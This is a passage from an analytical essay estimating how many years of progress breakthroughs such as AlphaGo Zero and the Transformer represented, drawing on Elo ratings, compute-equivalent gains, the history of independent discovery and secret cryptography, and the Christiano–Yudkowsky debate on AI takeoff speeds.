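At the top of the scale, rating gaps no longer match handicap stones. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 was over 1,500 points above the best human's, according to *truth from zero*. At 230 points a stone, the best human should need more than six stones for an even game. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest current Go programs. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the organisers gave him two stones and extra time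 to make the chances roughly equal. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the next two.

Three games are a tiny sample, the extra time must have helped, and humans have learned a great deal from Go programs since 2017. But the programs have improved too, and two stones is far fewer than six. Either a handicap stone is worth far more than 230 points at this level, or self-play ratings overstate the gap, or both.

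Very large Elo gaps may be overstated. A gap of 3,200 points implies that the weaker program would win about one game in 100 million, so nobody can measure it by having the two programs play each other. It has to be estimated by adding up smaller gaps between programs of intermediate strength. If each new version is especially good at beating closely related programs, each of the smaller gaps will be slightly too large, and these errors will add up.

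Suppose half of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over the Lee Sedol version is inflation of this kind. That removes about 740 points and leaves 2,460, or 12.3 years of progress. Subtracting five years for elapsed time and two for hardware leaves a lead of just over five years, at the bottom of Christiano's range.

An error in the starting date could instead raise the estimate. Christiano dates his baseline to 2012, but AlphaGo Zero's advantage over Crazy Stone is also roughly 3,200 points, and Silver and colleagues tested Crazy Stone for a paper published in January 2016. If 1,900 was still the best rating in 2015, the baseline could be dated to that year, only two years before AlphaGo Zero. The lead before deductions would then be 14 years instead of 11. Christiano's best guess of ten years is therefore reasonable, but the inputs are too uncertain to favour it over eight. A lead of under five years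 would require several inputs to be wrong in the same direction.

### Converting compute

Language models have no equivalent of a Go match, and their test scores often don't go back far enough to show the rate of progress before a breakthrough. For a new training method, it is often easier to estimate how much compute it saves. The *compute-equivalent gain*, G, is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of the new one. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2.

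Let g be the factor by which ordinary algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed each year. After t years it has cut the requirement by g × g × g and so on, or gᵗ in all. The new method is worth the number of years at which gᵗ equals G:

years = ln G / ln g

If ordinary progress cuts the requirement threefold each year, a method that cuts it ninefold equals two years of progress, because 3 × 3 = 9, and one that cuts it 81-fold equals four. The formula uses logarithms because the savings multiply from year to year, so even very large gains convert to a modest number of years.

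### The Transformer by historical data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated both G and g from past results. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size, training data and publication date. The measure of performance was loss, which is a model's error in predicting the next piece of text. Their starting point was a standard formula for how loss falls as models grow:

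loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. They represent algorithmic progress by letting each parameter and each piece of data become more effective at a steady rate every year. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, progress at about this rate cuts the compute needed by a factor of around 22,000, which they round to 20,000 when they convert the Transformer's gain into years.

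To estimate the Transformer's effect, researchers multiplied the predicted loss by one extra constant whenever a model used the new design. Their data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The Transformer lowered the loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, the older designs would have needed 7.2 times the compute to achieve the same reduction.

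A factor of 20,000 over nine years is almost exactly threefold a year, so

ln 7.2 / ln 3 = 1.8 years

This is the "nearly two years" that Ho and colleagues report. Their 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.3 to 45.7, which makes the Transformer worth between 1.1 and 3.5 years of algorithmic progress. The top of the interval is about fourteen times the bottom, but the number of years only about triples.

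The yearly rate is uncertain, though these figures treat it as known. Another way to do the calculation is to count halvings of the compute requirement. A 7.2-fold gain is 2.85 halvings, which take two years at 8.4 months each. At the two ends of the interval for the halving time, they take 13 months or 41 months. The rate contributes about as much uncertainty as the gain does.

The rate also has a flaw. A lead over the earlier trend should use a rate from before the breakthrough, but this one covers 2014 to 2023, which includes the Transformer. Dividing the 20,000-fold total gain by the Transformer's 7.2 leaves about 2,800-fold over nine years, or 2.4-fold a year. At that slower rate, the Transformer is worth 2.2 years. The correction is bigger for larger gains, and for a gain of 45.7 it raises the answer from 3.5 years to 5.7. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the trend from the non-Transformer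 models alone, but this left about half of the data, and the result was too noisy to use.

The researchers' statistical model is suited to measuring progress over several years, and they say experiments are a better way to measure a single innovation. They did not control for the length of text that models had to handle, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages. The estimate may also be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute well.

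### An advantage that grows with scale

Ho and colleagues gave the Transformer a single constant, so their model could hardly detect an advantage that changes with scale. Their estimate of the advantage is 6.6 for models trained with 10²² operations and 7.2 at 10²⁵, almost the same despite a thousandfold difference in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran an experiment that could detect such a change in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

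They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were a standard choice for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. The researchers trained both designs at many sizes on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) separately for each design. All the models were tiny by current standards, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each design, they then fitted a curve to the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute, C:

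loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the unpredictability in the text itself, which no model can remove. The exponent α, which determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match an LSTM that used C operations, a Transformer needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

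At a loss of 5.3, Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a loss of 4.4, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. They put the advantage at about 77 times for the amounts of compute in use in 2017, and at 352 times for a typical notable model of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. (The last figure is for an early style of Transformer, which follows the advice of 2020 on how to balance model size against data.)

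Later refinements to the Transformer explain little of this. When the researchers undid four of them, the older version needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, and its exponent was almost the same.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The 2023 figure comes from extending the curves to tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest models in the experiment. The researchers estimated that total algorithmic progress up to 2023, including other innovations, was 3,360-fold. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper had put the same total at 6,930. AI researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the gap.

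### Where the figure of 60 came from

Gundlach and colleagues describe their estimate of 77 as slightly larger than previous ones, and say that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the change from LSTMs to Transformers. But the estimate in Ho's paper is 7.2. In the same section, Ho and colleagues explain compute-equivalent gain by quoting Hernandez and Brown's finding that a Transformer from 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 with 61 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues probably rounded 61 to 60 and credited it to Ho and colleagues.

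The mix-up matters because it makes the two papers seem to agree. Hernandez and Brown compared two systems, three years apart, on English-to-French translation, whereas Ho and colleagues averaged over many models of ordinary text. The new figure of 77 is more than ten times Ho's estimate and well above the top of that estimate's interval. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that lies between the two, at 20 to 50 times for around 10¹⁹ operations.

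The papers are easier to reconcile if the advantage depends on scale. Gundlach's estimate for the smallest models is almost the same as Ho's average. The papers differ on larger models, but Ho's analysis had little ability to represent how the advantage changes with scale.

### Which compute, and which rate?

How many years of progress a method is worth depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. Every column of the table but the last uses Ho's threefold yearly rate, so that only the gain varies. The last column uses a faster rate, which includes growth in compute as well as better algorithms.

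| Estimate of the Transformer's gain | G | Years of algorithmic progress | Years of all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 45.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, loss of 4.4 | 29 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute | 77 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
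| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 352 | 5.3 | 2.2 |

A researcher who compared the two designs on very small models would have put the Transformer about two years ahead. At the scale of 2017's notable models it was four years ahead, and at the scale of 2023's it was more than five. The lead would have grown after 2017 even if nobody had improved the design, because labs were using it with more compute. An estimate of how far ahead the Transformer put the field when it appeared should therefore use the compute of 2017. Today's compute gives a larger number, which is the right one for estimating how much the Transformer contributes to today's models.

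This also makes it hard to recognise a breakthrough early. Researchers usually test new ideas on small models, where a method with a better exponent may show only a modest advantage or none. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

"A year of progress" can mean progress from better algorithms alone or from algorithms and faster computers together, and the last column of the table uses the second meaning. The old rate of 200 points a year in the Go calculation included faster computers, but Ho's threefold rate does not. Over the same nine years, the compute that labs used to train models grew about a millionfold. Combined with the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, that makes 22 billion-fold growth, or about 14-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of 7.2 equals nine months of progress. The last column is therefore the one to compare with AlphaGo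 Zero. In it, the Transformer's lead is roughly nine months to two years, against Christiano's five to 11 years for AlphaGo Zero. Much of the difference is because Go programs had been improving slowly.

The formula stops being useful when one method makes up most of the trend. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the algorithmic progress they could explain up to 2023, measured in logarithms, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Without that move, the improvement over eleven years is only 9.5-fold, or 1.23-fold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold gain would equal 29 years of progress. That is not a believable estimate of the delay, because researchers without the Transformer would have worked on something else.

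A related error is to add up the years that several innovations were each worth, because the total can exceed the progress that took place. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. Those gains multiply to 21.7, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. At a threefold yearly rate, the separate gains add up to 2.8 years, while the combined gain is worth 1.9.

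### What neither conversion measures

Neither formula can show when someone else would have found the method. AlphaGo Zero would have been just as far ahead of the trend even if a rival lab had been a month from finishing the same program.

Christiano blurs this distinction when he first says that DeepMind was about six years "ahead of schedule" and then grants that it was about five years ahead of its nearest competition. Past ratings support only the first claim. According to Grace, individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of the earlier Go programs. Christiano says that there had been extremely little investment in playing Go better, and that even the first AlphaGo took much more engineering effort than any previous attempt. Ten years ahead of trend therefore means ten years at the pace of a small and mostly amateur field. A second company with DeepMind's budget might have needed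 far less time.

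## How often others were already close: the record of independent discovery

If DeepMind had never built AlphaGo Zero, the wait for an equally strong program would have depended on how close other groups were to building one. The counterfactual delay is short when another group has nearly finished the same work, and it can be very long when no one else has started.

The best evidence that others were close is an independent duplicate, in which a second group makes the same discovery without learning of the first. A near miss, meaning a serious attempt that fell short, is also good evidence. A competing project that was under way shows that somebody thought the problem worth pursuing, though it may have been years from success. A known precursor, an earlier work containing part of the idea, is usually the weakest evidence. For example, when Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948,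 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already patented a similar device in 1926. But Potter (2025) points out in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that almost certainly nobody could have built a working one with the materials available in 1926, and the idea remained unusable for much of the next 22 years.

### Inventions made more than once

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010). Five men each claimed to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not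 depend on any one inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He had collected more than 260 cases of his own, and he hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Once a scientist publishes, others working on the same problem have little reason to finish, and their work never enters the record. Many discoveries credited to one person might therefore have been made by others if the first had not published. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished when he died in 1810. Later scientists made the same discoveries independently.

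The hypothesis is hard to refute, because if nobody finds a rival, a defender can say that publication stopped one from finishing the same work. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton also acknowledged that his cases were incomplete, because historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Two groups may have made a discovery only because a hundred were looking for it, and with ten it might have taken decades. Merton concluded that "inevitability" holds only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified.

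He also thought that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to do so. This matters for a breakthrough that combines several advances, because different groups might find the parts at different times. The delay would then last until somebody had the final part and put them all together.

Lists of duplicates show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody has counted the discoveries missing from the lists. Potter tried to fix this by taking about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looking for rivals to each. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them (55%), counting workable descriptions like Lilienfeld's and serious attempts that failed. For 72 (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close. Potter tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's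 process for hardening rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

These figures are high, but they don't support the strongest claims about simultaneous invention. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, but Potter found no known rival of any kind for about 85 of the inventions he studied.

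### What chance alone would produce

Merton thought that single discoveries needed a special explanation. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modelled the number of discoverers as a matter of chance, and in his model single discoveries are common even when most problems are within somebody's reach. He used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent attempts and each has a small chance of success. If an average of μ groups would succeed in making a discovery, the probability that exactly k of them do is

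μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are possible and that μ is 1, so that on average one group would succeed at each. The formula then gives these results:

- Nobody makes 368 of the discoveries.
- One group makes each of another 368.
- Two groups make each of 184.
- Three or more groups make each of the remaining 80.

The groups make 632 discoveries, and 368 of them (58%) have a single discoverer. The other 42% would still have been made if any one group had been missing. Potter's figure of 38% is close to that 42%, though he included near-successes and looked only at famous inventions.

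Among discoveries that are made, the share that are single depends heavily on μ. It is 31% for an obvious target with a μ of 2 and 95% for an obscure idea with a μ of 0.1. A historian who knows only the average across all discoveries could be badly wrong about a particular one.

In the Poisson model, a single discovery is one that no other group would have made in the period, while in Merton's account another group was working toward it and gave up. The list of published discoveries is the same either way, but without the first group, the discovery could have come a few months later in Merton's account and decades later in the Poisson model. To tell the two apart, researchers need a record of finished but unpublished work.

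### Scooped projects

Structural biology has a record of independent discovery in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database where journals require researchers to deposit each three-dimensional protein structure they work out. The database normally keeps a structure secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the deposit and release dates to find teams that had solved the same or a very similar protein without seeing each other's results. They counted a pair as a race if the second team had deposited its structure before the first team's became public, but left out near-ties, in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart.

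In the spring of 2013, teams in Irvine, California, and Leiden deposited structures of the same protein complex a week apart. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races like this one between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

The losing team's structure became public an average of 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the winner's. This is close to a direct measurement of how long the field would have waited without the winner, since the second team had already done the work and would probably have published first. But the average can't be much longer than this, because the database releases every structure after a year even if no paper has appeared.

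Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 projects in which the losing team had collected its data but had not yet deposited a structure when the winner's came out. The average gap was 2.13 years. This probably overstates how long the losers would have needed on their own, because many of them broadened their projects after learning that they had lost. But they could also use the winner's structure to help solve theirs, which would have shortened the gap.

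The study's survey weakens one of Merton's arguments. According to the London Review of Books, Merton took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that rivals were close behind them. But the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the true figure was about 3%. Scientists may worry about rivals far more than the number of rivals justifies.

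Other evidence also suggests that ordinary research is rarely duplicated. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy cites a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, in which 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5% of projects would be scooped before they were finished.

Clancy turns such figures into a waiting time by treating them as an *arrival rate*, the chance per year that some group makes a given discovery if nobody has yet. If the rate is r, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. After twenty years, that chance is 54–67% at a rate of 2–3% a year, and 12% at a rate of 10%, which Clancy suggests as a possible rate for important ideas.

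The same formula gives the typical delay. With an arrival rate of 2.5%, the chance of rediscovery reaches one half after 27 years. At 10% it takes between six and seven years, and at 50% it takes one. Anyone who says a rival would have made the same breakthrough within about a year is therefore assuming an arrival rate about twenty times that of an ordinary research project.

Researchers can often see in advance which problems matter, and many of them choose the same ones. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that were the subject of a race earned 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

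### Discoveries that stayed secret

Publishing a discovery normally ends the race to make it, so nobody finds out when the other groups would have finished. When a discovery is kept secret, other researchers cannot copy it and have no reason to stop working on the problem. If nothing leaks, the time until someone else makes the same discovery is about the best historical measure of how much later it would have come without the first group.

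The best-known case is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, though Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes his scheme as thoroughly impractical. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks described what was essentially the RSA algorithm, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced in 1977. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a method very like the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ revealed this work only in 1997, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman had not known about it.

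Accounts of the British work give different dates. Schneier's article puts Ellis's paper in 1960, and the Department of Defense puts the work of all three men in 1973. Williamson's own report, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, is a better guide. It cites Ellis's report of January 1970 and Cocks's note of November 1973, so Williamson must have finished it after both.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It is a way to break ciphers by choosing pairs of messages with known differences and studying how the differences change during encryption. IBM researchers discovered it in 1974, while the company was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* later described the safeguards IBM had built into the cipher from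 the beginning. The first public account was Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, dated 19 July 1990.

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6–7 years |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3–4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2–3 years |
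| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | about 16 years |

The first three gaps come from one story, so they are not independent measurements, but they do show that a lead can shrink quickly. GCHQ had the basic idea at least six years before academic researchers did, but took almost four years to find a practical method. The academic researchers went from the idea to RSA in about a year.

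The sixteen-year gap is more surprising. DES became a national standard in 1977, and Coppersmith says that many cryptanalysts looked for shortcuts to break it, yet nobody published this attack for another 13 years. One reason may be that IBM had strengthened DES against this method, so anyone who tried an early version of the attack on it would have had little success.

These gaps are probably shorter than those for most secret discoveries. We know about them because the organisations eventually disclosed their work, and they had much more reason to do so after somebody else had published the same thing. A secret discovery that nobody repeats may well stay secret. But few people outside governments studied cryptography in the 1970s, and a larger field would probably have caught up sooner. We can't estimate a typical delay for AI from four gaps in one small field, but they show that even an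 important idea could realistically take others several years to rediscover.

### Near-simultaneous results in AI

Other groups were already close to several AI breakthroughs. In 2011, for example, a Swiss group that included Dan Cireşan and Jürgen Schmidhuber used graphics chips to train neural networks of the same general type as AlexNet, and won contests in recognising traffic signs and handwritten Chinese characters. These tasks were narrower than sorting photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories, but the group had the main ingredients at least a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

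At least one other group knew how to train networks like AlexNet and had good results to encourage it, but no other team at ImageNet in 2012 came close, so this was a near miss rather than a duplicate. Without AlexNet, a similar result would plausibly have come one or two years later. That is a guess, but it is well below the three to six years by which AlexNet beat the earlier trend.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced two days apart that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems. The Olympiad takes place once a year and everyone receives the new problems at the same time, so the companies would have announced their results in the same week even if one had been ready the previous autumn and the other only that July. We can infer only that neither was more than about a year ahead, since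 Google DeepMind had narrowly missed gold in 2024 and OpenAI had not announced any such result.

Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. No annual contest set the date. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. If a proof had been equally likely to arrive on any day in those roughly 47 years, the chance of a second arriving on the same day as the first would have been about one in 17,000.

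The two releases must therefore have been linked. AI models may have recently become good enough to solve the problem, so that the arrival rate rose steeply for every leading lab at once. Or OpenAI may already have had a proof and released it when it saw Anthropic's. Both could be true. In either case OpenAI was close behind, but we can't tell from the release dates whether it found its proof that day or weeks earlier. To measure the gap, we would need to know when each company's model first produced a correct proof.

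Leading AI labs are never fully independent. They read the same papers, hire people from one another, and buy similar chips. Some of these links don't matter for the counterfactual delay. If Lab A and its rival both relied on a paper from a university, the rival would still have had the paper if Lab A had done nothing. But if the rival heard a rumour about Lab A's method from a new employee, its success is weak evidence of how soon it would have found the method alone. Even a rumour that something works can lead a lab to spend money on an idea it had been ignoring.

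Extra competitors also raise the chance of a discovery less when their success depends on the same thing. Suppose five labs each have a 20% chance of finding a method in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they all need the same new chip and will all succeed as soon as it arrives, the probability is only 20%. Counting the labs in a race can therefore make us too confident that somebody would soon have succeeded.

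The estimated delay also depends on whether one imagines removing a single discovery or the whole lab. Without the discovery, rivals could still use the rest of the lab's published work. If the lab had never existed, they would also have lacked its earlier papers and perhaps some of their own staff, so the delay could be much longer.

### Discoveries with no known rival

Rivals may have been close to some of the 85 inventions for which Potter found no parallel effort, but stopped when they heard the news or failed without leaving a record. There is also a bias toward overstating how often others were close. People who compile lists of duplicates find the cases that somebody noticed, often because of a quarrel over priority, and historians study the origins of famous inventions much more thoroughly than those of obscure ones.

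Patent records avoid some of this bias and contain very few duplicates. Until 2013, the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy cites 1,329 decisions in such cases from 1998 to 2014 and compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02%. This figure must leave out inventors who gave up before applying, but even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would be only about 2%.

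Scientists in peacetime may converge on the same problems partly because they read one another's work, and not just because those problems come next. The First World War delayed scientific journals from enemy countries by more than a year, and citations to work from the other side fell 85% from their prewar level. Clancy reports that the titles of papers from the two sides became steadily less alike as the war went on.

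Mathematicians had a similar experience during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. When he was able to ask a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes such inventions and parallel efforts were still common. But he did not separate these inventions from those everyone had wanted in advance, and he admits that this makes his evidence weak.

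People had set Olympiad gold and a proof of VP ≠ VNP as goals years before anyone reached them. It is harder to judge how close other groups were to a new training method or network design, because dozens of groups may want a better model while only one is trying the idea that will produce it.

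## Would AI have stalled for years without the Transformer?

A team at Google published the Transformer in 2017, when many groups wanted better language models. The best-argued case that AI would have stalled for years without it appeared in 2021, in comments under a later part of the debate between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Christiano replied that nobody can tell the answer just by looking at history, and that it depends on which idea one imagines removing.

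### What the Transformer replaced

Translation systems built from recurrent networks such as LSTMs used one network to read the sentence into a running memory of fixed size and another to produce the translation from that memory. They translated long sentences poorly because the memory had to hold the entire sentence.

*Attention* lets the second network look back at the original. Before writing each word, it gives every original word i a relevance score sᵢ, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

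wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

It then uses these weights to average its representations of the original words, so a word with a weight of 0.9 supplies most of the average. *Self-attention* applies this process to each word of a text, weighting the other words of the same text.

The Transformer uses self-attention instead of a running memory to carry information between words, so it can process every word of a text at once during training. An LSTM has to finish the ninth word before it can start on the tenth.

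### The case for a long stall

Christiano had said that he would not count the move from LSTMs to Transformers as a big jump, because the measured gain was too small. He added that he would be surprised by an idea that made a method scale when it hadn't before. A commenter replied that the Transformer was such an idea, and described what would have happened without it. OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent counterpart of GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and gotten little for the money. Nobody would have built the larger models that came next. Recurrent networks would have stayed below 100 million parameters, and the field would have waited for a new approach or for far more compute.

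This argument holds only if recurrent networks could not have made good use of more compute, funding would have run out, and no other method was on its way.

### Did recurrent networks stop improving?

There is good evidence that LSTMs scale worse than Transformers. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times as much compute removes 19% of a Transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of an LSTM's. The LSTM still keeps improving with more compute, only more slowly. In December 2017, researchers at Baidu also reported that the error of LSTM language models fell along a smooth power law as the training data grew. The limit on the size of recurrent networks was not strict either, since Google's 2016 translation system was one with over 200 million parameters.

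The commenter's other example, from speech processing, implies that an LSTM would need only about six times as much compute as a Transformer, even after a 36,400-fold increase in scale. The commenter regarded this as a lower bound because the task was so easy that neither design had much room to improve.

Yudkowsky suspected that the older networks would have failed at the scale of the first GPT, OpenAI's Transformer of 2018. Christiano thought almost any method works badly far beyond the scale it was developed for unless people keep adjusting it as they scale it up. After 2017, few people were adjusting LSTMs. Without the Transformer, many more would have been, so the performance of a neglected LSTM at large scale understates what LSTMs could have achieved.

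Training speed was a more serious obstacle, because an LSTM has to take its steps in order even with unlimited chips. But researchers at Salesforce had already published a partial solution in November 2016, a recurrent network that did most of its computation in parallel.

### Why no rival appeared

Once the Transformer existed, researchers who wanted a better language model could use it, and had much less reason to spend years on an alternative. So we can't tell what would have happened without it "by simply looking" and seeing that no miraculous recurrent network ever turned up, as the commenter thought we could.

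Some researchers went back to recurrent designs anyway. In 2023, a group led by Bo Peng released RWKV, a recurrent network with up to 14 billion parameters. Others developed state-space models (SSMs), which also carry a running memory but update it by a simpler rule that lets a computer calculate many steps in parallel. *'RNN' directory*, an online bibliography, lists many 2024 papers on such models, including *Transformers Are SSMs*.

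In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia ran one of the larger comparisons of state-space models and Transformers, using models with 8 billion parameters. The state-space models matched or beat the Transformers on many tasks, but did worse when they had to copy from a text or learn from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with a few attention layers did better on average than the pure Transformer.

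In a remark quoted in the online discussion *Were RNNs all we needed?*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that architecture isn't fundamentally important, since so many designs "roughly match Transformers," and that the training data matter most. His conclusion goes too far, because the old LSTMs did fall behind. The newer designs also benefited from years of work on Transformers. By then, developers knew how to keep very deep networks stable, how to prepare enormous datasets, and that a large language model was worth building. Without the Transformer, researchers in 2018 would have had to learn all this with a weaker design.

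There is also evidence that good alternatives are hard to find. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* argues that Transformers are not special. Darcey, a graduate student in language processing, doubted this and replied that if slightly better designs were easy to find, researchers would already have found them. Companies such as Google presumably assigned teams to look for them after 2017. But those teams had to beat the Transformer. Without it, a new design would only have had to beat the LSTM and keep improving with scale, which is much easier.

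These later models show that a large, capable language model can be built without self-attention, but they don't show when somebody would have built one if the Transformer had not been invented. The six years from the Transformer to RWKV may overestimate the delay, because few people were looking for alternatives, or underestimate it, because those who did look had so much help.

### Attention from 2014 to 2017

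Christiano pointed out that combining attention with LSTMs was already popular by 2017. In his view, the Transformer roughly amounted to taking that combination and removing the LSTM.

In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system. Others had the same idea. Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism in 2013 to generate handwriting, and in October 2014 he and two colleagues at DeepMind published a network that read from an external memory in much the same way.

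Researchers then applied attention within the text being read. In January 2016, Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata at Edinburgh described an LSTM that could look back at earlier words in the sentence it was reading. Five months later, Google's *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) described a network without recurrence that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The network uses attention to match up parts of the two sentences, then compares each pair and combines the results. It set a record on a standard test with almost ten times fewer parameters than earlier models, even though it ignored word order. Adding Cheng's form of attention within each sentence gave the network a little information about word order, and its results improved further.

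That is most of the idea of the Transformer, a year early. But judging pairs of short sentences is much easier than writing a translation, so nobody could have been sure the approach would carry over. The paper is also weak evidence that the Transformer team had a rival, because Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote both papers.

Facebook is a better candidate. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper came out, its researchers published a translation system with attention but no recurrence. It used convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours and let a computer process the words in parallel. Facebook's researchers had not found the Transformer, but they had solved one of the main problems it solved, and their system beat Google's recurrent one.

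### Innovation or industry?

The dispute reflects a much older one about how technology advances. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution, with people building on each other's inventions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both described their disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". Yudkowsky's model is the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. No one would have foreseen it from a graph of progress in transport. Christiano answers that the first aeroplane hardly mattered to travel, and that by the time aeroplanes were good enough to matter, many people were working on them and progress had become steady.

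In another exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that a small idea rarely has a big impact without a lot of further work. He argued that the more people have already searched an area, the more work it should take to do much better. He expected jumps to shrink as AI grew, and thought the Transformer was already a much smaller jump than AlexNet.

Christiano conceded, however, that the Transformer counted against his view. From the translation results in the original paper, he estimated that it had matched earlier systems with 10 to 100 times less compute. Another commenter checked the numbers and got anything from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on the calculation, so Christiano may have conceded more than he needed to.

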